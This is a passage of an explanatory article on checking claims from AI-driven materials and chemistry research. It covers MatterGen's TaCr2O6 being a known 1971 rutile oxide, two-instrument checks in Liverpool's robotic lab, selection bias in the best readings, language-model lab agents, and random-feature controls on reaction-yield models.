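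The program first compares two ordered crystals in the usual way. If they don't match, it looks for elements that could plausibly replace each other. Two elements qualify if their atomic radii differ by less than 30 percent and their electronegativities, which measure how strongly atoms attract electrons in a bond, differ by no more than 1. About 95 percent of the pairs that share positions in the ICSD meet this test. Tantalum and chromium qualify, with radii of about 1.45 and 1.40 ångströms and electronegativities of 1.5 and 1.7. The program then randomly distributes the qualifying elements over their positions in one of the crystals and checks whether the other crystal is an ordered version of the result. If the database entry is already disordered, the program needs only this last comparison.

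With the new program, the share of crystals counted as new in a sample of a million fell from 68 to 61 percent. In a search for strong magnets, the number counted as stable, new and distinct from one another fell from 248 to 59, so about three quarters of the apparent finds were variants of one another or of known materials.

To test the program, the team generated 24,256 ordered versions of 1,196 known disordered crystals. The program matched each version to the crystal it came from and to no other. But each version had the same composition as its original crystal, so the test did not cover crystals that mix the same elements in different proportions.

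The program compares two ordered crystals only if their elements occur in exactly the same ratio. For disordered entries it allows a difference of up to 10 percent. The team chose to count a compound with a different ratio as a different material, but acknowledged that this is an open question.

### From 32,768 candidates to one pellet

For its laboratory test, the team tuned MatterGen to the bulk modulus, which measures how strongly a material resists compression. A pressure of 2 gigapascals, or about 20,000 atmospheres, shrinks a material with a bulk modulus of 200 gigapascals by 1 percent. The team generated 8,192 candidates for each of four target values and filtered them.

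| Step | Candidates left |
|---|---|
| Generated | 32,768 |
| Contain oxygen, which usually makes synthesis easier | 7,919 |
| Near the convex hull, according to a fast machine-learning model | 2,196 |
| Not duplicates and not in the reference set | 551 |
| Predicted to stay stable when the atoms vibrate | 119 |
| Within 0.03 electronvolts per atom of the hull, according to DFT | 75 |
| Chosen by experts for synthesis | 4 |
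| Made | 1 |

The successful candidate was TaCr₂O₆, which MatterGen had generated for a target of 200 gigapascals. Collaborators at the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology ground chromium powder with tantalum oxide, using two chromium atoms for each tantalum atom. They heated the mixture to 1,200 °C for 12 hours, pressed it into pellets and heated those to 1,500 °C for 36 hours.

MatterGen had predicted an ordered crystal, but the X-ray pattern fitted a disordered one. Zeni and colleagues disclosed the mismatch and called the product a disordered version of the prediction. By their analysis, the product made up about 98 percent of the sample, and the rest was chromium oxide. Microsoft called the product "a novel material" in its announcement, *MatterGen*.

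The team had compared the X-ray pattern with eight structures on or near the calculated hull for these elements, including the predicted ordered structure, and reported that none matched even partially. One was TaCrO₄, but not in the relevant crystal structure.

### An oxide from 1971

Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, identified the MatterGen sample as a member of a known family. Chemists first reported Ta₀.₅Cr₀.₅O₂, also written TaCrO₄, in 1971, and others published its structure in 1972. Both that compound and the MatterGen sample have the structure of rutile, a titanium dioxide mineral, with tantalum and chromium sharing the metal positions at random.

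The two descriptions look different, but each lists only one of the four oxygen atoms in the crystal's repeating block, because symmetry determines the other three. Crystallographers give an atom's position as fractions of the block's edges. The 1972 description lists an oxygen atom at (0.295, 0.295, 0), and the MatterGen team's file lists one at (0.197, 0.197, 0.5), which is at a different height in the block.

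To compare them, we can rotate the 1972 crystal a quarter turn around its vertical axis. This moves an atom from (*x*, *y*, *z*) to (−*y*, *x*, *z*), so the listed oxygen goes to (−0.295, 0.295, 0). Adding 1 to a coordinate gives the same position in the neighbouring block, so this is equivalent to (0.705, 0.295, 0). Doing the same for the other three gives the right-hand column below.

| Oxygen atoms in the MatterGen sample | Oxygen atoms in the 1972 structure, after the turn |
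|---|---|
| (0.303, 0.697, 0) | (0.295, 0.705, 0) |
| (0.697, 0.303, 0) | (0.705, 0.295, 0) |
| (0.803, 0.803, 0.5) | (0.795, 0.795, 0.5) |
| (0.197, 0.197, 0.5) | (0.205, 0.205, 0.5) |

The two crystals are the same apart from the proportions of the metals. Every horizontal coordinate differs by 0.008, or about 0.04 ångströms, which is less than the measurement uncertainty. The edges of the two blocks differ by less than 0.1 percent in one direction and 0.6 percent in the other.

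### Why the software missed it

Juelsholt suggests that MatterGen treats similar structures as different because it can't fully account for the freedom to choose different repeating blocks. A rotated description could mislead a person comparing two files by eye, but it probably didn't mislead the software, since matching programs exist largely to handle this freedom. MatterGen builds its crystals from random starting points, so there is no reason to expect their repeating blocks to follow a database's choice, yet the software matched 39 percent of them to known crystals or versions of known crystals. Juelsholt does not report running the matching program on the two structures.

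The proportions are a more likely reason. The program would never have compared TaCr₂O₆ with an ordered version of TaCrO₄, because their ratios differ. The rule for disordered entries is less clearly worded, but if the 10 percent means a tenth of each element's own share, the program would have skipped the 1972 structure too. Tantalum makes up one ninth of the atoms in TaCr₂O₆ and one sixth of those in TaCrO₄, so its share is a third lower, and chromium's is a third higher. In that case the software worked as designed, and the problem was the decision to treat a new ratio as a new material.

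A better rule might flag any candidate whose elements already form a disordered crystal with the same framework, in any proportions, and leave the decision to a chemist. It would raise some false alarms, but these would take little work to check once only 75 candidates are left.

### The reference set and the training set

The subtitle of Juelsholt's article says that MatterGen "predicts compounds from the training dataset". This confuses the training set, which the model learned from, with the reference set, which the team compared its output with to judge novelty.

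The experimental structure from 1972 was in the reference set. It can't have been in the training set in that form, because MatterGen is trained on and generates only ordered crystals. The training set did contain three related ordered structures with the formula TaCrO₄ and the rutile framework, two from the Materials Project and one from Alexandria. Juelsholt points out that these are ordered only for the DFT calculation, and that all the experimental evidence suggests the real compound is disordered.

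The novelty check failed to connect the candidate with a known family, even though the reference set included a member of that family. How much of the discovery can be credited to MatterGen also depends on its training set. The model was trained on crystals with these three elements in this framework, and it generated another one with more chromium. It did not copy a training example, but this is a much smaller step than finding an unfamiliar compound.

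Databases can also contain compounds that don't exist. The Materials Project listed a rutile crystal with the formula Ta₂CrO₆ as experimentally verified. According to Juelsholt, this is an error because the rutile structure distorts once tantalum makes up more than about 65 percent of the metal. An entry like this can mislead a model during training and make a novelty check reject a candidate that nobody has made.

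### Atoms that do not move

Juelsholt also disputes the composition of the sample. Atoms in a crystal vibrate, which spreads them out slightly and weakens the X-ray peaks, especially at high angles. Rietveld refinement allows for this by multiplying each peak's intensity by

exp(−2*B* sin²θ / λ²)

where *B* increases with the amount of vibration. For the metal atoms in this sample, Juelsholt obtained a *B* of 0.88 square ångströms. With X-rays from a standard copper source, that lowers a peak at a 2θ of 30 degrees by about 5 percent and one at 100 degrees by about 35 percent.

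In the MatterGen team's refinement, the vibration was zero for every atom, which is physically impossible because atoms move a little even at absolute zero. Leaving out vibration can also distort the composition. It makes the model's high-angle peaks too strong, and one way to weaken them is to put fewer electrons in the metal positions. Chromium has 24 electrons and tantalum has 73, so the error biases the result toward chromium.

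Juelsholt refitted the team's published X-ray data starting from the 1972 structure and got a composition of Ta₀.₄₃Cr₀.₅₇O₂, which is closer to the known compound than to the predicted one. In this fit, the sample also contained about 10 percent chromium oxide instead of 2 percent. A standard measure of misfit, for which 1 is ideal, fell from 3.6 to 1.5.

The zero vibration probably explains only part of this disagreement. Juelsholt's *Supporting Information for Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* (2026) lists eight further fits with *B* fixed at values from 0.1 to 1.5, and the tantalum share of the metal ranges only from 0.41 to 0.44. If removing nearly all the vibration lowers the share only to 0.41, something else must explain the remaining gap to the team's figure of one third. The team copied the proportions in its disordered model from MatterGen's formula,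 so its fit may never have tested any others.

Juelsholt accepts that the revised composition may also be wrong and recommends measuring the sample again. Juelsholt could get realistic vibrations only by assuming that a slit in the X-ray instrument widened as the angle increased, and the team had not described the instrument in enough detail to confirm this. The eight fits vary the vibration, but all rely on this assumption.

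The proportions of the starting ingredients can't show which analysis is right. The team started with two chromium atoms for each tantalum atom. Adding up the metals in both compounds gives about 2.1 chromium atoms per tantalum atom for the team's analysis and 1.8 for Juelsholt's. Both are close to 2 given the uncertainties, because the chromium missing from Juelsholt's main compound is in the extra chromium oxide.

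After a referee pointed out that tantalum in TaCr₂O₆ would need an unstable charge of 6+ if chromium had its usual charge of 3+, the team also examined the sample by X-ray photoelectron spectroscopy. This technique knocks electrons out of a material's surface and measures their energies, which indicate the atoms' charges. The team found tantalum at 5+ and chromium at both 3+ and 4+. Equal amounts of the two kinds of chromium would balance the charges in TaCr₂O₆, since 5 + 3 + 4 = 12, the total negative charge of six oxygen atoms. But Juelsholt's composition also requires both kinds, with about a quarter of the chromium at 4+, so finding both fits either composition.

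The claim of novelty fails despite this uncertainty. The rutile family of tantalum–chromium oxides runs from pure chromium dioxide to about 65 percent tantalum, and both proposed compositions are well inside that range.

Juelsholt thinks peer review should have caught the zeros. The referee who examined the synthesis asked about atomic charges, the failed attempts and the grinding procedure. None of the published reports mentions the vibrations, which were in the team's public files.

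### When a new ratio might count

A program could generate endless new formulas from such a family. Juelsholt would count a new member as an important discovery only if nobody had known that these elements mix in this structure (or at least nobody had explored that range of compositions), or if the exact ratio improves a property of the material. The first condition does not apply here, so the case for TaCr₂O₆ as an important discovery depends on its stiffness.

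The MatterGen team reported a bulk modulus of 169 gigapascals for its material, lower than the 181 that other researchers had measured for TaCrO₄. But this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of composition because of how the team arrived at 169.

The team pressed a diamond tip into the pellet at four places. This measures Young's modulus, *Y*, which is resistance to stretching or squeezing in one direction. The bulk modulus *K* then follows from

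*K* = *Y* / 3(1 − 2ν)

where ν, Poisson's ratio, describes how much a material bulges sideways when squeezed. The team did not measure ν but used a DFT value of 0.30. The four results ranged from 141 to 169 gigapascals, with an average of 158. The team chose the highest as its best estimate because gaps in the pellet would make the readings too low. This is a reasonable argument, but the claim that the material came within 20 percent of its target depends on it. The highest value is 16 percent below 200 gigapascals, and the average is 21 percent below.

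The result is also sensitive to Poisson's ratio, ν. Measurements on TaCrO₄ imply a ν of about 0.25, which would lower the bulk modulus calculated from the team's best reading from 169 to 135 gigapascals. The TaCrO₄ sample was also hot-pressed, which leaves fewer gaps than the MatterGen team's method. The difference between 169 and 181 gigapascals could therefore come from the pellets and the assumptions rather than the ratio of tantalum to chromium.

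Juelsholt further argues that if MatterGen could predict stiffness accurately, it should have proposed TaCrO₄ first. This doesn't follow, because the team asked for crystals with a bulk modulus of 200 gigapascals, not the stiffest possible, and its filters were meant to discard known compounds. Juelsholt also calls TaCrO₄ superhard, but its measured hardness is about 12 gigapascals, far below the conventional threshold of about 40. Bulk modulus measures resistance to compression, while hardness measures resistance to scratching or denting.

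The MatterGen team told the referees that the synthesis was a proof of concept, meant to show that chemists could make a generated crystal and that its measured property would be close to the target. The team did not claim that the material was useful. Its limited claim partly holds, because the combination of elements that MatterGen proposed does form a stiff oxide, although chemists already knew that it did.

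### A French article from 1978

Like TaCr₂O₆, Cr₂MoO₆ was already known when the experts chose it as one of the four compounds, although the software had classified it as new. The *Peer Review File* shows that a referee recognised it as a compound chemists had made in 1978 at high pressure and high temperature.

This failure occurred because the 1978 compound was not in the ICSD, so it was not in the reference set and no matching rule could have found it. A literature search might also have missed it, because the article's French title gives only a general formula for a family of oxides and doesn't mention chromium or molybdenum. The referee wrote the formula as MoCr₂O₆, with the elements in a different order from the team's version.

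Checking the literature would also have helped with the chemistry. The team had tried and failed to make Cr₂MoO₆ in air at ordinary pressure, first at 750 °C and then at 900 °C. The referee said this was not surprising, because the original synthesis had used high pressure. The team added a note about that synthesis to its supplementary material.

Of the other two compounds, LaMoO₄ did not form, and the attempt at Mn₃NiO₆ gave a pattern resembling that of a known manganese–nickel oxide. One of the four had therefore existed for decades, and another belonged to a known family. These proportions can't be applied to MatterGen's output as a whole, because the experts had favoured compounds with few elements and easily available ingredients, which earlier chemists were also most likely to have tried.

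### How far the criticism extends

Juelsholt searched MatterGen's public predictions for other known compounds and found only a group of iron-based oxides. The team had already said that these were probably ordered versions of disordered crystals with the structure of table salt.

Mn₅Fe₃O₈ is one of them. MatterGen's version has a repeating block 4.50 ångströms wide and 8.84 high, almost two cubes stacked on top of each other. If the height were exactly twice the width, the crystal's X-ray pattern would be identical to that of the ordinary disordered oxide. The block is about 2 percent shorter than that, which adds peaks to the calculated pattern. Juelsholt can't rule out that this crystal exists, but thinks that manganese and iron would mix at random in practice. The team's matching program had linked a generated crystal with this formula to a known disordered oxide, so the check worked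 in this case.

One chemist's search found no other known compounds, but this is only moderate evidence that the rest are new, because the search could have missed some too. It is still a reason not to treat the TaCr₂O₆ case as proof that MatterGen mostly reproduces known materials.

Juelsholt concludes that a person must inspect every prediction, which removes much of the speed expected from such models. That seems too pessimistic, because only crystals that someone plans to make need their history checked. The team had only 75 candidates left when the experts took over, and a specialist spending an hour on each could finish in about two weeks. A team that publishes a total for the whole list has a harder problem, because the total depends on the matching rule, as the fall from 248 magnets to 59 shows.

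Juelsholt did not contact the MatterGen team before publishing, and the team does not appear to have replied in public. In August 2026, Microsoft's announcement still described TaCr₂O₆ as novel.

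## Second instruments and second laboratories in automated chemistry

The A-Lab identified its powders with X-rays alone. Chemists who make molecules in solution usually want at least two kinds of measurement before accepting a result, and a group at the University of Liverpool built a robotic laboratory that follows this practice. In the *Peer Review File* for its article, the group cites the critique of the A-Lab and attributes that dispute to software analysing a single kind of measurement without supervision.

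### What mass and magnetism reveal

A molecule has a fixed set of atoms and therefore a definite mass. It usually survives being dissolved, so a chemist can pump a mixture through a column that slows some molecules more than others and examine each one as it comes out. This doesn't work for powders like the A-Lab's, because an ordered oxide differs from a disordered one in how its atoms are arranged over thousands of repeating blocks, and dissolving the powder would destroy that arrangement.

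Mass spectrometry gives molecules an electric charge and measures the ratio of their mass to that charge. The result narrows down which atoms a molecule contains, but shows little about how they are joined unless the instrument also breaks the molecule into fragments. Ethanol and dimethyl ether, for example, both have two carbon atoms, six hydrogens and an oxygen, so their masses are the same.

Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) easily distinguishes ethanol from dimethyl ether. The instrument holds the sample in a strong magnetic field and records the radio frequencies its hydrogen nuclei absorb, which depend on the atoms around them. All six hydrogens in dimethyl ether have the same surroundings and give one signal, while those in ethanol have three kinds of surroundings and give three signals, with areas in the ratio 3:2:1. Mixtures are harder to interpret with NMR because their signals overlap,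 and mass spectrometry can miss molecules that don't pick up a charge. Since the two methods fail for different reasons, each is a good check on the other.

### Both instruments must agree

*Autonomous mobile robots for exploratory synthetic chemistry* (Dai, Vijayakrishnan and colleagues, 2024) describes the Liverpool laboratory, where wheeled robots carry samples from a synthesis machine to a mass spectrometer and a benchtop NMR instrument, both of which people can also use. Chemists chose the ingredients and set the pass criteria in advance. Software then gave each reaction a pass or fail on each instrument, and in the screening experiments only reactions that passed both went forward.

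The first campaign imitated drug chemistry. The synthesis machine combined three molecules with two partners each, aiming for six products. For the NMR test, the software added up the spectra of the starting materials and measured how much the reaction mixture's spectrum differed from that sum. A large enough difference meant that something had reacted. For the mass spectrometry test, the mass of the intended product had to appear among the main peaks. Five of the six reactions passed. The machine repeated those five on a larger scale, and the software compared the new spectra with the old ones, because reactions can go differently in larger quantities. All five matched, so the machine then attached further pieces to the products.

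One of the final products, compound 13, had an extra ring that the intended molecule lacked. The ring changed how the atoms were joined but not their number, so the product had the expected mass. The software was using mass spectrometry alone by then, because the benchtop NMR instrument could not separate the crowded signals of these larger molecules. A person found the problem later by inspecting NMR data from the purified product, and X-ray diffraction of a single crystal, rather than a powder, confirmed it.

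Dai and colleagues take this as an argument for using both instruments, but compound 13 would probably have passed the two-instrument rule from the first stage as well. It had the right mass, and the NMR test required only that its spectrum differ from those of the starting materials, which it would have. A larger-scale repeat would also have matched if the ring formed every time.

### Cages, repeats and guests

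The second campaign was harder to check because nobody could predict what would form. Metal ions can hold organic molecules together in many different assemblies, some of them hollow. The robots tried 18 combinations of ingredients, and the chemists listed 110 possible assemblies with 1,110 mass-to-charge values.

With so many values on the list, a stray peak could easily match one by accident. The rule therefore required at least two peaks from the same assembly at different charges. Suppose an assembly has a mass of 4,000 units, including several negative ions of 100 units each. If it loses four of these ions, it has a mass of 3,600 and a charge of 4, so it appears at 3,600 / 4 = 900. If it loses five, it appears at 3,500 / 5 = 700. Peaks at both 900 and 700 are much better evidence for this assembly than either peak alone.

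A reaction passed the NMR test if its spectrum had about as many signals as the starting materials, but in new positions. A symmetrical cage gives few signals because many of its atoms have identical surroundings, while a mixture of different products gives many.

Each test let through false positives when used alone. Together they passed two of the 18 combinations. One formed a cage containing four zinc ions, and the other formed a helicate, in which strands wrap around two zinc ions. The synthesis machine then made each product six more times. The group told the referees that human researchers almost never repeat a synthesis this often, which is probably true. The repeats are good evidence that the recipes are reliable, but much weaker evidence that the products were identified correctly, because a misidentified product could form just as reliably.

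The machine then tested function by adding six small "guest" molecules to the solutions, and the software looked for shifts in the NMR signals that would suggest a guest had bound inside. Three guests bound to the cage and none to the helicate. Helicates of this kind have no cavity, so the helicate was in effect a negative control. The results agreed with earlier studies of similar assemblies. These binding results support the identifications better than the six repeats do, because a wrong structure would have been less likely to produce the expected binding pattern.

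The rule also rejected reaction 9, which may have been interesting. It passed the NMR test, but none of its mass peaks matched the list. Chemists have since failed to grow crystals good enough to identify the product, which could be an assembly missing from the list or one that breaks up in the mass spectrometer. The rule could also reject an irregular assembly with many NMR signals, or a regular one if the low-field instrument blurred its signals into what looked like too many peaks.

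Requiring two tests to agree inevitably rejects some real successes. If each test recognises 90 percent of them and the tests' errors are independent, only 81 percent pass both. That loss is reasonable when the next step is expensive, but harder to justify in a search meant to find the unexpected. Dai and colleagues reduce the loss by saving the data from every failed reaction, and mention that the software could weight the two instruments differently. *Digitizing chemical discovery with a Bayesian explorer for interpreting reactivity data* describes another robotic platform, which combines NMR, mass spectrometry and chromatography with software that interprets reactions probabilistically.

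One referee asked for the number of correct and incorrect passes and fails for each instrument and for the two together. The group instead pointed to its supplementary material, where chemists had assessed the reactions one by one and compared the 18 combinations with manual experiments on a stronger NMR instrument. Most projects check less than this, but a table of totals would have been more useful to anyone deciding whether to trust the rule elsewhere.

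The group was more cautious about claiming novelty than the builders of the A-Lab had been. Nobody had previously reported that the zinc cage binds cyclohexanol, one of the guests, but the group did not claim this as a discovery because a similar iron cage was already known to bind cyclohexanol.

### Measuring hydrogen instead of naming a substance

The same laboratory's earlier robot avoided most of these problems because its goal was simpler. *A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger, Maffettone and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that searched for mixtures that produce hydrogen from water under light. It ran 688 experiments in eight days, varying ten features of the recipe. After each batch, the software chose the next one using a statistical model's estimates of how much hydrogen untried mixtures would produce and how uncertain each estimate was. The search found mixtures six times as active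 as the starting ones.

A gas chromatograph, which separates gases and measures the amount of each, supplied the result of every experiment. The claim is that a certain recipe produces a certain amount of hydrogen, and testing it doesn't require working out the catalyst's atomic structure. An operator can check the instrument by injecting a known amount of hydrogen. If one of the ingredients had decomposed into something else, the group's explanation of the result might be wrong, but the recipe would still have produced the hydrogen. By contrast, a claim to have made a new substance is false if the substance turns out to be something else.

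Measurements can still mislead if the instrument or the conditions change during a search. A chromatograph that always read 20 percent too high would not affect the sixfold improvement, because the error cancels when one reading is divided by another. But if its readings rose by 1 percent a day, mixtures tested on the last day would look about 7 percent better than identical ones tested on the first. This drift would exaggerate the improvement, since a search that improves as it goes tends to test its best candidates last. Measuring a standard mixture at regular intervals would reveal the drift. Maffettone and colleagues give humidity and the batch number of an ingredient as examples of other variables that a laboratory may not log until somebody notices that they matter.

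### The luckiest reading

Picking the best result introduces a further error. Suppose a robot tests 688 mixtures that all truly produce 10 units of hydrogen, and random error gives the readings a standard deviation of 1 unit. Most readings will fall between 9 and 11, but the highest will average about 13.1. Reporting that reading as the best mixture's output would suggest a 31 percent improvement where none exists. With only ten mixtures, the highest reading would average about 11.5, so the error grows as the robot tests more mixtures.

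Repeat measurements correct this error, provided that they are new. Four new readings of the winning mixture will average about 10, give or take 0.5, and the apparent improvement disappears. Including the original lucky reading would raise the average to about (13.1 + 4 × 10) / 5 = 10.6, which is still too high. A similar but smaller error returns if the robot repeats its ten best mixtures four times each and reports the highest of the ten averages, which will be about 10.8 if the mixtures are equally good. The winner then needs another set of readings that played no part in choosing it.

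Usually some mixtures really are better than others. If the true values in the example also vary, with a standard deviation of 2 units, the highest of the 688 readings will average about 17.0, and the true value of that mixture will average about 15.6. The robot has found an excellent mixture, but its reading is too high by about 1.4 units on average.

Luck can't explain a sixfold improvement unless the readings were extremely noisy. If each reading had a random error of 10 percent and the group had relied on the highest single reading from 688 equally good mixtures, the true improvement would still be about 4.6-fold. The ranking of the leading mixtures is less certain, because small differences between them could easily be noise. This calculation also doesn't show whether the search algorithm found them faster than random choice would have.

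### Five laboratories and a laser film

Experiments repeated in one laboratory share its instruments, suppliers and habits. A project on organic lasers might avoid this problem, because it involved laboratories in Toronto, Vancouver, Glasgow, Illinois and Fukuoka. Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues (2024) report in *Delocalized, asynchronous, closed-loop discovery of organic laser emitters* that the project found 21 new materials that matched or exceeded the best then known.

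These materials are carbon-based molecules that amplify light in a laser through stimulated emission, in which light passing through the material triggers energised molecules to emit more light of the same kind. According to the Acceleration Consortium's announcement (2024), earlier researchers had tested only 10 to 20 new candidates in several decades. This project made and tested more than 1,000 in two months, out of over 150,000 possibilities. The chemists built the molecules from standard blocks, and cloud-based planning software used results from all the sites to decide what each should make next.

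The software assigned the laboratories different molecules. In the announcement, Felix Strieth-Kalthoff, one of the project's leaders, explains that it would waste resources for Toronto and Glasgow to make the same molecule or nearly the same one. This is sensible for a search, but it means that the five laboratories did not all check each result. The announcement also credits the arrangement with allowing rapid replication. A shared system does make that possible, but this one assigned molecules to avoid duplicate work.

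The clearest transfer between laboratories came at the end, when chemists in Vancouver made larger amounts of material and sent it to Japan. There, a Kyushu University group that specialises in organic lasers built and measured the final devices. Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues report that this work verified "best-in-class stimulated emission in a thin-film device". The 2023 preprint described the larger-scale synthesis as automated, but the same sentence in the published abstract omits that word.

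The Japanese device measurements used different people and equipment to test whether the screening was a good proxy for what the project wanted. A molecule can look excellent in the screening measurements and perform badly in a film, where its neighbours may absorb or quench its light. The results support the claim of utility much more strongly for the material that reached a device than for the other materials on the list of 21.

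Amplifying light in a film is also easier than making a laser that runs on electricity. Laser Focus World's *Electrically pumped organic diode laser comes to fruition* describes how some researchers who reported such lasers early on had mistaken other effects for lasing. Around 2000, Jan Hendrik Schön's fraudulent claim at Bell Labs made researchers more suspicious. A laboratory that built an electrically driven laser from one of the 21 materials would need further tests to rule out the effects that misled earlier groups.

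### Language models at the bench

In these projects, people wrote the decision rules or search algorithms. Language models let people describe a task in ordinary words and have a program plan the chemistry. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* describes Coscientist, an early example from 2023 built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Coscientist searched the internet, did the calculations and wrote the code for a liquid-handling robot. The robot's heating and shaking module came out after GPT-4's training data ended, so Coscientist had to use information the model could not have memorised. People moved the plates between machines but made none of the decisions.

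Coscientist carried out two standard reactions that join carbon atoms, the Suzuki and Sonogashira couplings. Its developers identified the products by running pure samples of the expected compounds through the same instrument and comparing the mass spectra. This is an excellent test of identity, and more specific than the Liverpool software's check, which matched a calculated mass. It required pure samples of compounds that were already known, so the experiment was a positive control rather than a discovery. The developers also had the system plan the work several times to see whether it chose the same reagents, which tests the consistency of the planning but not of the chemistry.

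ChemCrow, from about the same time, gave GPT-4 access to 18 chemistry tools. In *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024) report that it planned the synthesis of four known compounds, an insect repellent and three catalysts, and that a robotic platform at IBM made them. ChemCrow also helped to propose a new light-absorbing molecule, meant to absorb most strongly at 369 nanometres. The team had it synthesized and measured its absorption peak at 336 nanometres, so the prediction was only approximate. The evidence for the molecule's identity and its absorption comes from the project itself.

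Expert chemists and a grading program based on GPT-4 compared ChemCrow's written answers with those of GPT-4 working without ChemCrow's tools. The experts generally preferred ChemCrow, especially for its chemical accuracy. The grading program preferred plain GPT-4, whose answers were fluent and looked complete even when the chemistry was wrong. The program was a poor check because it used the same model that produced the answers, and so probably had the same gaps in chemical knowledge. Current models are much better at chemistry than GPT-4 was, but a grader that shares the gaps of the model it grades is still a weak substitute for an instrument or an independent chemist.

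By 2026, language models were directing experiments on a much larger scale. The OpenAI agent that worked with Ginkgo Bioworks, for instance, ran more than 36,000 reactions, with a reported 40 percent saving in the cost of making a protein. Like the hydrogen search, the project aimed to improve a measured number, so there was little risk of announcing a substance that did not exist. There was a larger risk of choosing a recipe whose measurement was high by chance. If all 36,000 reactions had used different but equally good recipes, and each protein measurement had a random error of 10 percent, the best recipe would appear to give about 42 percent more protein than it did. Because the cost per gram is the cost of the ingredients divided by the yield, that recipe would look about 29 percent cheaper without being any better.

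That case is deliberately extreme, since recipes differ in quality, a careful laboratory measures each more than once, and savings from cheaper ingredients don't depend on a lucky reading. But a saving of 40 percent is close enough to 29 percent that fresh measurements of the winning recipe matter much more than they did for a sixfold gain in hydrogen. The work took place in Ginkgo's laboratory, while the benchmark came from a published result. A laboratory with no stake in the outcome could settle much of the remaining doubt by making the protein with both recipes side by side, using the same equipment and the same prices.

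Language-model agents also designed Brunnsåker and colleagues' yeast experiments, where the second check, by mass spectrometry, came from the same group.

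## Testing whether the algorithm earned the result

The Liverpool robot's sixfold gain in hydrogen production was too large for lucky readings to explain, but its search software contributed to that gain only if a cruder search would have done worse. Similarly, a model's prediction can be right for reasons unrelated to the science built into it. Researchers can test both cases by removing the part that supposedly mattered and measuring how much worse the result gets.

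### Random numbers in place of chemistry

In *Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling using machine learning* (2018), Ahneman, Estrada and colleagues at Princeton and the drug company Merck tried to predict the yield of the Buchwald–Hartwig reaction, which drug chemists use to attach nitrogen to a carbon ring using palladium. The reaction tends to work poorly when the ingredients contain an isoxazole, a small ring with adjacent nitrogen and oxygen atoms. The team added isoxazoles to the mixture as separate molecules and measured how much each one interfered with the reaction.

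Robots ran every combination of 15 starting rings, 4 ligands (molecules that tune the palladium), 3 bases and 23 additives, for a total of 4,140 reactions, or 4,608 with controls. Software calculated 120 chemical properties to describe each reaction, such as the charges on particular atoms. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, was trained on 70 percent of the reactions and predicted the rest with an R² of 0.92, where 0 means no skill and 1 is perfect.

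Kangway Chuang and Michael Keiser of the University of California, San Francisco, replaced the chemical properties with random numbers and retrained the same kind of model. *When Yield Prediction Does Not Yield Prediction*, a 2023 review by Voinarovska, Kabeshov and colleagues, reports that R² fell only to 0.91 and the typical error rose from 7.8 to 7.9 percentage points.

This works because each ingredient kept the same random numbers wherever it appeared, so the numbers identified the ingredient. Each additive took part in 180 reactions, about 126 of which were in the training data. Suppose the average yield is 40 percent, reactions with ring A average 55 percent, and reactions with additive B average 30 percent. A good first guess for A and B together is 40 + 15 − 10 = 45 percent, which requires no knowledge of what A and B are. A random forest can also learn exceptions, such as an additive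 that lowers the yield only with one ligand.

The random split therefore tested whether the model could fill gaps in a table when its training data included examples from every row and column. Filling gaps is useful to a chemist who wants to skip some of the experiments, but the test gives almost no evidence of how the model would perform on a new molecule. The data set is also much smaller than it looks for testing performance on new molecules, because its thousands of reactions use only 23 additives.

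### Leaving out whole ingredients

A model given random numbers in place of chemical data should fail on an additive missing from its training data, because the new additive's numbers mean nothing. Ahneman and colleagues had already tried such a test. They held back the eight additives on the third of their three plates, trained on the others and got an R² of 0.83. But Chuang and Keiser found that models without any chemistry did about as well on the same eight. When they held back the second plate instead, the chemical model's R² dropped to 0.19.

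The original team explained both results in a published reply, *Response to Comment on “Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling”* (Estrada, Ahneman and colleagues, 2018). Six of the eight additives on the third plate gave average yields. A model with no information about them could still predict well by treating them as average, because its training data included all the rings, ligands and bases. The second plate held all four additives that severely poison the reaction, so the other plates provided no examples of severe poisoning for training. When the team swapped one of the four into the training data for an average additive, the chemical model's R² rose to 0.64, compared with 0.19 for a model that used a yes-or-no label for each ingredient.

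The team then built 14 test sets by moving one, two or three of the poisons into the training data, and varied the information it gave the model about the additives.

| Information about the additives | Average R² over 14 tests |
|---|---|
| Calculated chemical properties | 0.63 |
| None | 0.54 |
| Random numbers | 0.47 |
| Yes-or-no labels | 0.36 |

Estrada and colleagues conclude that the chemical properties clearly help. They probably do, but by less than the comparison with labels suggests. Labels for unfamiliar additives do worse than no information at all, so the fair baseline is the no-information score of 0.54, which the properties raise by 0.09. The 14 tests also overlap heavily, since they rearrange the same few additives. In another set of tests, the team ranked the additives by yield and held back every fourth one from the middle of the ranking. The model using chemical properties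 averaged 0.69, and the one using labels averaged 0.61. A chemist with a new additive could not arrange the training data this way, because the additive's yield would be unknown.

The reply also reports a different control, in which the team shuffled the yields among the reactions. R² fell to −0.01, which the team took as proof that the model had captured meaningful information. It had, but R² would also fall for a model built on random numbers, because shuffling the yields breaks the link between a name tag and its yields. This control can detect a model that has learned nothing, but it can't show whether a model has learned chemistry or just names.

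Laboratory tests gave better evidence that the properties were chemically meaningful. The properties that mattered most in the original model suggested that some isoxazoles were themselves reacting with the palladium. Ahneman and colleagues mixed a palladium compound with two isoxazoles from opposite ends of the range for one of these properties. One did not react, while the other formed a new palladium compound within an hour. When the team added a starting ring as a competitor, the palladium reacted with the ring and the isoxazole in roughly equal amounts. This supports the proposed mechanism regardless of how the model made its predictions. The team conceded that it could have reached the same hypothesis by other means, so how much credit the model deserves is still debatable.

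Keiser interprets the random-number results cautiously in UCSF's *Training computers to think more like scientists* (2019), explaining that chemical features may well matter but that the study had failed to prove it. Olexandr Isayev, a chemist outside both groups, told Chemistry World that the truth was "probably somewhere in between", and the held-out tests support his view.

Later models have scored even higher on the same table of reactions. Voinarovska and colleagues describe one that reached an R² of 0.957 there but only 0.049 on reactions from AstraZeneca's laboratory notebooks, a drop that a chemist could not have predicted from the first score. Some of the drop must come from the notebooks, which cover only 750 very varied reactions. Yields are also noisy outside a single robotic set-up. In large databases, Voinarovska and colleagues found that yields from repeats of the same reaction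 had a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points.

### How much faster than guessing

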